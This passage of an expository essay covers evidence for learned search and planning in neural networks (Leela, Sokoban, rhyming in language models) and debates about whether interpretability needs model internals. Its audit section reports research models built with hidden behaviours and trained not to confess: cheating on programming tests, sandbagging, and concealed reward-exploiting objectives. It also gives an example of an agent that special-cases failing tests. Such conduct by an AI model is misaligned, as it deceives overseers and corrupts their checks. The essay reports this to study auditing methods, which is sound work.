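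The last layers improve the network's play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2268, while the version without the last layer had only 1670. The training objective also favours the correct moves in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues tested the puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, it gave the correct move an average weight of 93.1%. They suggest that the network learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it in positions where it fails.

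These results confirm that the network represents future moves, but they make it harder to describe the whole network as an optimiser. Its final choice depends partly on look-ahead and partly on preferences that can override the look-ahead. Nobody has found a single objective inside the network that accounts for both.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The evidence for search is stronger in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle on which Guez and colleagues tested networks by observing their behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of the same design. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

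The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they trained probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board alone. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received activations from only one square, so it could hardly have worked out a route itself.

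When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When they made the network wait five steps at the start of a level, the plan became more accurate during the wait, which helps explain why waiting improves the network's results. During training, the plans also appeared at about the same time as the benefit from waiting.

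To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a long route and a short route, which the network normally takes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route to the activations at its start. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels. In levels where they tried to steer a box instead, the box took the long route 80.6% of the time. With directions from random probes, the success rates were 27.8% for the player and 4.1% for the box.

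The network therefore represents a future sequence of moves, and changing that representation changes what it does over many steps. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker. In some examples, the arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route, then switch to a longer one that works. In others, the network reassigns boxes to different targets. This looks like evaluation, but the evidence comes from individual levels and doesn't show how the network rejects a route.

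Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) addressed that gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights of a similar network. The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one value for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of these channels store parts of the plan, which they could read directly without training a probe. For instance, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

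The researchers tested this classification by removing the information that the channels carry over from earlier steps. The network solved 57.6% fewer levels when they did this to all 59 plan channels, and 10.5% fewer when they did it to the other 37. Because disrupting more channels might do more damage whatever their type, they also tried a random 37 of the plan channels, and the network solved 41.3% fewer levels.

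The network builds a plan in the following way:

1. It starts short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. At each round of computation, it extends these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A set of weights for each direction carries a high value from one square to the next, so these weights contain part of a model of how boxes move.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a path that runs into one and erase its last few steps, which lets another path develop.
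4. Where two paths would push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other. The one with the higher value grows stronger and the other disappears.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the last step in a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both paths are present at first, but a small difference between them grows until only one is left. When the researchers cut the connections through which the paths suppress each other, both remained.

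The researchers also used their account of the network to change what it does. Making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large let it solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on boards of 10 by 10. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and they treat the values in the plan channels as its objective. Targets give a path positive values, obstacles give it negative ones, and the values determine which path the network takes. They also found that this learned objective differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, but the values in the channels don't fall as a path gets longer. The network still usually takes short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress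 the longer ones.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a full search with an objective. The network represents several paths, rejects those that fail and selects among the rest. The objective is the most debatable part. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, but in this network the same value records both that a box will go somewhere and how good that would be. The preference for short paths results from which path finishes first, rather than from a score.

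A closer counterpart to the "dearest" edit would be to change what the network treats as a target and test whether it plans as well for the new one. This would help distinguish a search whose goal can be replaced from a mechanism that only connects boxes to targets.

The Sokoban network's recurrence may also matter, because it lets the network reuse the weights that extend a path as often as needed. A transformer can't do this within a single pass, so the Sokoban results are limited evidence about what transformers learn.

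*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) tested whether a group of AI agents could replicate Bush and colleagues' study. The agents had the study's research question and a trained Sokoban network, but no access to the study's results or the internet. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings, as judged by another AI model. They did best at reading future actions from the network's activations and worse at changing its behaviour, and they did not find that it plans from both ends.

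The original paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind these agents, so the replication isn't fully independent. Memorisation can't fully explain the result, though, because other systems built on the same or similar models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. The replication is stronger evidence that the network represents its future actions than it is for any particular account of the search.

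### Rhymes that language models plan

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could choose words that make sense and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced its computations through features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Before the model begins a line of rhyming verse, it activates features for words that could rhyme at the end. These candidates then affect how it writes the whole line.

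*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) identifies one experiment as the clearest evidence that the model plans its rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the planned words and added a feature for a different word. This changed the ending only when they intervened at the line break before the second line, several tokens before the rhyme. If the model chose its rhyme at the last moment, interventions near the end of the line should have had the most effect.

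Lindsey and colleagues' experiment shows that the model represents a future word and that this representation influences what it writes. The model also has several candidate words available at once, but the evidence doesn't show that it scores them against an objective. It might instead activate words that often rhyme with the previous line and use the most strongly activated one. Anthropic says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

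Researchers have since looked for this kind of planning in models with public weights. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the target rhyme at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it chooses the intervening words to reach that rhyme. The paper requires evidence of both, and reports implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

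Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious about backward planning. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the rhyme features changed the final word and some of the words leading up to it, but the overall results suggest that the models lack strong backward planning. Such a model may represent the final word in advance but choose each word leading up to it only when it reaches that point.

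Probes have produced similar results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 synthetic couplets and tested them on another 200. In ordinary text, probes predict a later word less accurately the further away it is. In the couplets, however, probes at the end of the first line did much better than probes closer to the rhyme. Among smaller models from three families, this signal at the line break grew stronger with model size.

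This is weaker evidence than Lindsey and colleagues' experiment. The last word of the first line determines which sounds rhyme with it, so a probe there could succeed by detecting how the first line ended, even if the model had not yet chosen a word to end the second. The paper therefore describes the representations as compatible with planning.

### Gradient descent in context

The rhyme studies found represented futures without an objective. A well-known claim about transformers describes the reverse, an objective without any represented future.

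A model shown that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4 can answer that 3 becomes 6, even though its weights don't change. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers solve problems like this by performing linear regression in context, and are therefore mesa-optimisers whose objective is to reduce the regression error. The proposed method is gradient descent, which improves a rule in small steps and which developers also use to train the transformer itself.

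The idea is easiest to follow with the rule y = wx, where w is unknown. We start with w = 0 and measure the error as half the sum of (y − wx)² over the examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η then gives

w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)

With η = 0.2, the two examples give w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

A transformer can get the same answer with a simplified form of attention. It multiplies each example's input by the new input to measure how similar they are, weights the example's output by the result, and adds up the weighted outputs. Multiplying the sum by 0.2 gives 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. The two calculations are the same arithmetic in a different order, so a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent.

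The same equivalence makes the claim hard to establish from one step, because someone could also describe the layer as averaging the examples by similarity, which doesn't involve improving w or any w at all. Repeated improvement would be more convincing. With η = 0.1, successive steps of gradient descent predict 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. If successive layers of a transformer produced this sequence, it would be reasonable to say that the network was reducing an error.

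There are reasons to doubt that this explains how ordinary language models learn from examples. Jenner and colleagues point out that studies of this kind use models trained specifically for simple tasks, which a single simple algorithm can solve. Also, gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers often change when the examples in its prompt are rearranged. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but not against a version in which the model takes a step after each example, because the order would then matter.

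If the claim is right for some transformers, they carry out a kind of optimisation by adjusting a rule to reduce an error. But they don't represent future steps or compare courses of action, so Taufeeque and colleagues say this isn't agentic behaviour and regard their Sokoban network as the first example of an agentic mesa-optimiser.

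## Whether understanding a model requires inspecting its internals

Researchers have inspected chess and Sokoban networks and found parts of a search that nobody could have confirmed from the outputs alone. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers conclude more generally that we can't understand a model without looking inside it. Applied to safety, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Whether a model is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs.
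2. Black-box explanations depend only on a model's outputs, and models that run different algorithms can have the same outputs.
3. What matters most for safety is what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested, and its program determines that.
4. To find out whether a model is safe, we therefore have to inspect its program.

The first step is Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and the second follows from the proof that programs with identical outputs get identical explanations. The third step concerns safety. If someone added a line to Program 1 in the route model that returned the higher cost whenever either cost was above 4, the program would still give the right answer for all 16 pairs. Testing those pairs would never reveal the extra line, but anyone who read the code would see it.

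This is a good reason to read the program whether or not it searches. A traveller has good reason to care about the extra line, but not about whether she is using the original Program 1 or Program 3, since those two agree on almost every pair of costs. Search matters for safety less directly. A model that searches for the wrong thing may pursue it competently in a new situation, like the agent that learned to reach red objects instead of doors.

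The conclusion also covers three claims that need different evidence. The first is that we need a model's internals to identify its algorithm. The argument supports this, except where limits on size or time let us rule out some algorithms from the model's behaviour. A weaker claim is that internals help us predict what the model will do. The argument makes this plausible, and it could be true even if ordinary tests usually helped more. The most ambitious claim is that a thorough inspection would be enough to assure us that the model is safe, which the argument gives no reason to think.

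### What counts as understanding

Kästner and Crook give a philosophical version of the argument in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by studying its internal parts. They complain that most research on explaining AI uses a separate method for each situation and never shows how a system works as a whole. LIME can help someone choose between two classifiers, but they argue that even many LIME explanations wouldn't show how a model turns inputs into outputs or what it will do in a new context.

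One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them online. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. An explanation that highlights the label doesn't show why the model relies on the word instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. A single query with a labelled apple also reveals the mistake, but only once someone has thought of trying it. Knowing about these neurons gives researchers a reason to try it, and to expect the same trick to work with other objects and words.

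For Kästner and Crook, understanding a system means knowing which components matter and how they work together, well enough to predict and control the system in new situations. Their example of good practice is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of the image classifier InceptionV1, which found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters, spread over five layers, that detects curves. Olah and colleagues generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families and traced their connections back to the input. They used artificial curves to check that the neurons weren't just recognising particular curved objects. They also set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they thought they had found, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original circuit. This is strong evidence for their account, but the account covers only the early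 layers of the network.

Kästner and Crook's standard concerns prediction and control, so whether meeting it requires inspecting a model's internals is partly an empirical question. Well-chosen tests might sometimes predict a model's behaviour better than a partial account of its neurons would. Kästner and Crook call the two approaches complementary, and accept that mechanistic work may be worth the resources it takes only where the stakes are high.

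In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat knowledge of a model's internal mechanism as necessary for understanding its behaviour. They compare a model seen only from outside to an oracle. We might believe an oracle because it has usually been right, but it gives no reasons for its predictions. In their view, the computation that produces a trained network's outputs already contains an explanation of them, and the researcher's task is to extract it.

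They distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The formula (a + b − |a − b|)/2 is a behaviourally faithful explanation of Program 1, but its steps are wrong because Program 1 never adds the two costs.

If understanding a model means knowing the steps it carries out, then it obviously requires inspecting the model's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version is therefore easier to defend than Kästner and Crook's as a claim about algorithms, but it leaves open whether someone could predict a model's behaviour without this kind of understanding.

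### Many explanations of one network

Looking inside a model may not be enough to identify its algorithm, even if it is necessary. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to let them go through the candidate explanations systematically.

Researchers commonly use two strategies to explain a model by inspecting its internals. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. Researchers check the match by changing those neurons and seeing whether the output changes as it should under that algorithm.

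Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two. Both matched the network perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

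When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

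Some of this ambiguity comes from duplication. Suppose a program runs Program 1 and Program 3 side by side and returns the larger of their results, which are always equal. An investigator who deletes Program 3 sees the same answers and may report that the model searches. A colleague who deletes Program 1 may report that it uses a formula. Each has found a circuit that reproduces the behaviour. They could resolve the disagreement by keeping both programs and raising one result at a time by one. The output rises by one in each case, so both programs are connected to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about parallel pathways, and shows that adding interventions on single components restores a unique answer in that case.

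A more serious problem is that researchers who are free to decide what counts as a match between an algorithm and a network could classify a lookup table as a search. Suppose Program 2 numbers the cells of its table from 1 to 16, row by row, and uses the cell number to find its answer. For costs of 3 and 2, the cell number is 10. An investigator could decode 10 as "route a scores 3 and route b scores 2" and claim she had found Program 1's scores. Her claim would even pass an intervention test. If she changed the cell number to 9, which she decodes as scores of 3 and 1, the program would return 1, just as Program 1 would.

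The decoding mistakenly treats a single number as two separate scores. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) concludes more generally that this kind of matching is uninformative unless we limit in advance how the algorithm may be mapped onto the network. Such limits are assumptions about how networks store information, and they may be wrong.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their small networks differ drastically from language models, but later work has found similar problems in larger systems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. It tested every subset of each group of neurons that seemed to account for an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied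 seven choices that researchers must make when looking for a circuit. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

Researchers can respond by making narrower claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against assuming that a circuit that produces a behaviour is the only one that does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state each method's assumptions. Activation patching, for example, assumes that changing the activations doesn't switch on a parallel circuit that is normally inactive.

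None of this makes black-box explanations better at identifying algorithms. The network's weights and activations are fixed and known, and only people's simplified accounts of them vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may therefore be right that a network has a single ideal explanation, even if current tests can't pick it out. An investigator can also answer a particular question without finding a unique explanation. If every account that passed her tests included a step comparing options, she could reasonably conclude that the model compares options, without knowing which account was correct. But if some of those accounts described searches and others described formulas, as with the program that runs both, she would have to do more experiments.

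### How far a complete explanation is from reach

Inspection is also slow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that it considers hard to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

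ARC sets a demanding standard for an explanation. It has to estimate how accurate the network is by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. Here are the three networks that ARC describes in most detail:

| Length of the list | Parameters | Network's accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
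| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

With a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the ten-parameter network only has to identify the smaller number. ARC showed that the difference between its two outputs is always pa − qb, where a and b are the inputs, and p and q are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, these coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, p and q differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the inputs are almost equal. This predicts an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate from examples would have taken tens of thousands of them.

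ARC judges whether this is full understanding by adding up how surprising each fact in the explanation is, counting one bit for a check that could equally have gone either way. The signs of the weights and the sizes of some of them account for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4, and finding them nearly equal in the remaining two adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that training needed to find the network, and thinks it plausible that this one qualifies.

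ARC also built a version of this network by hand that is always correct. Its output works out to b − a for the first number and a − b for the second, and it selects the position with the higher output. At (2, 4) the outputs are 2 and −2, so it selects the first. We could describe this as scoring both routes and keeping the better one, which would make the network a tiny optimiser, or equally as a subtraction whose sign gives the answer. Both descriptions fit every weight and activation, so even complete knowledge of a network's internals may not settle whether it searches without a sharper definition of search.

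The 432-parameter network is too complicated to analyse region by region. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One computes the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compute similar maximums that leave one number out. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have denser connections. ARC used these ideas to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as ordinary sampling does.

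ARC considers fully understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, which have billions of parameters. The wider field also still has many unsolved problems, which more than two dozen researchers reviewed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, pointing out that the same patterns often recur within a network, that an abstract description may be detailed enough, and that findings about one model may carry over to others.

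They are probably right that a partial account is useful for many purposes. Taufeeque and colleagues, for instance, could describe how a Sokoban network extends and compares paths even though they hadn't explained every weight. But while finding a search only requires understanding the part of the network that performs it, showing that a network contains no search would require accounting for the rest of it too, including neurons like the 11 that ARC couldn't explain.

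### Methods that outlast an architecture

The online discussion about the term "model-agnostic" began with an argument that black-box methods are worth developing even if inspection currently reveals more. The most dangerous future system may have a different architecture from today's networks, and tools for inspecting today's networks may not work on it, but black-box methods would still work. The researcher who made this argument was unsure how likely such a change is and how hard it would be to adapt existing tools.

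One commenter replied that generality limits how much we can learn, because we can describe any system as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, but it is very hard to say anything useful about all Turing machines. Another described a classifier that recognises dolphins by the blue background when they are in water and by their shape elsewhere. Someone who ran black-box tests only on photographs of dolphins in water might never discover that the model also uses shape. If they found the circuit that responds to those photographs, they could try to work out everything that activates it.

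Architectures may change, which is a good reason to keep a set of behavioural tests that work on any system. But those tests would be no better at identifying an algorithm in a new architecture than in today's, and some methods for inspecting internals may also work on new architectures.

### Judging systems by what they do

Some researchers would rather study a model's behaviour more carefully than inspect its internals. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that we should evaluate AI agents as scientists study animals and people, by observing what they do, changing their surroundings and interpreting the results. In one of their examples, two agents each have to fix a bug. One writes special cases for the tests that failed, and the other repairs the underlying fault. Both pass the tests, but an evaluator who examined their edits would see the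 difference.

Cherep and colleagues criticise evaluation by a single score, not inspection. They say mechanistic interpretability complements behavioural tests, since a test can identify a pattern and researchers can then look inside the model for its mechanism. Under their definition, a behavioural test depends only on an agent's course of action. Such a test can distinguish the two bug-fixing agents, which act differently, but not Programs 1 and 2 in the route model.

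Behavioural tests can still reveal something about mechanism. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment by Raffin and colleagues that compared trained controllers for walking robots with a simple controller that moves the legs in a fixed rhythm. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse, while the simple one was unaffected because it doesn't use the sensors. This is good evidence about what information each controller relies on, but not about how it processes that information.

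A related view is that we should judge interpretability by its practical results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* discusses a version it credits to Nanda and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues consider this view as a response to their own findings. They suggest that if an explanation lets us predict or control a network, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well.

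This is reasonable as long as the practical test resembles the situation we care about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that success on a test supports a broader conclusion only if the test rules out other internal explanations that would also pass it but fail where it matters. In the route model with the extra line, the explanation "it returns the lower cost" passes tests in which no route costs 5, but fails when one does.

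### Audits with and without access to internals

To test whether access to a model's internals helps in practice, researchers can hide a behaviour in the model and compare investigators who have that access with investigators who don't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

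Sheshadri and colleagues taught the models these behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations or fictional documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one of which was more effective because it explicitly penalised confessions. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and in most conditions had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for each model and tool. These were some of the success rates:

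| What the investigator could use | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatically generated user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and many automatically written openings for the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

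In the last condition, the tool shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. The model then often reported faults it didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

Other tools that read or change activations did better, but whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five tools that use internals. For models given the stronger training, those tools lowered the success rate by an average of three or four percentage points.

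The best black-box tool gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it resembles the way they were trained. It requires more control over the input than a typical customer has, but not access to the weights.

One model was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator found this bias in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded eight times with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable concepts, 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools. Inspecting internals helped here mainly by suggesting what to ask. The autoencoder concepts included AI regulation, for example, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

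The low scores for internal tools are partly due to the investigator, which didn't always use its evidence well. One model cheats on programming tasks by writing answers for specific tests. The sparse autoencoder found concepts related to competitive programming in that model, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may use such tools better.

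Sheshadri and colleagues describe other audits that had different results. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it. Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Minder and colleagues found that an agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. This comparison requires access to the earlier version of the model.

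The way researchers build these test models may distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours and found that some of the models had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. Across 19 models in one collection, the hidden behaviour was easier to read with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate how well the logit lens works on normal ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, so its effects may be easier to find inside the model than a problem that developed gradually.

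These audits test whether inspecting a model's internals helps someone discover what the model does, rather than how it does it. On AuditBench, well-designed black-box tools helped more. An investigator who correctly guesses that a model favours Russia's interests succeeds whether the model weighs each answer against a goal or has simply learned to write in a certain way.

### Whether inspection would be enough

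Even if researchers could explain every circuit in a language model, they might not be able to assure the public that a product built on it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a language model by itself gives probabilities for the next token. The system that people use also includes a way of choosing tokens, and perhaps a search tool, a memory or several other models. A complete explanation of the network might not show what the whole system will do, especially if many systems interact. Kästner and Crook also accept that mechanistic work can't precisely predict all the effects of using a model in society.

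A correct finding about part of a network can also mislead. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the chess network Leela found the right move in its middle layers and then played a different one. Someone who had inspected only those layers would have had good evidence for a wrong prediction of Leela's move.

A network may also rely on concepts that nobody could translate into human terms, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They propose a principle of "explanatory optimism", which is that people with enough time and good enough explanations could understand most or all of what matters in such a network. They say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless some version of this principle is true, but they offer it as a conjecture and leave the argument for it to future work.
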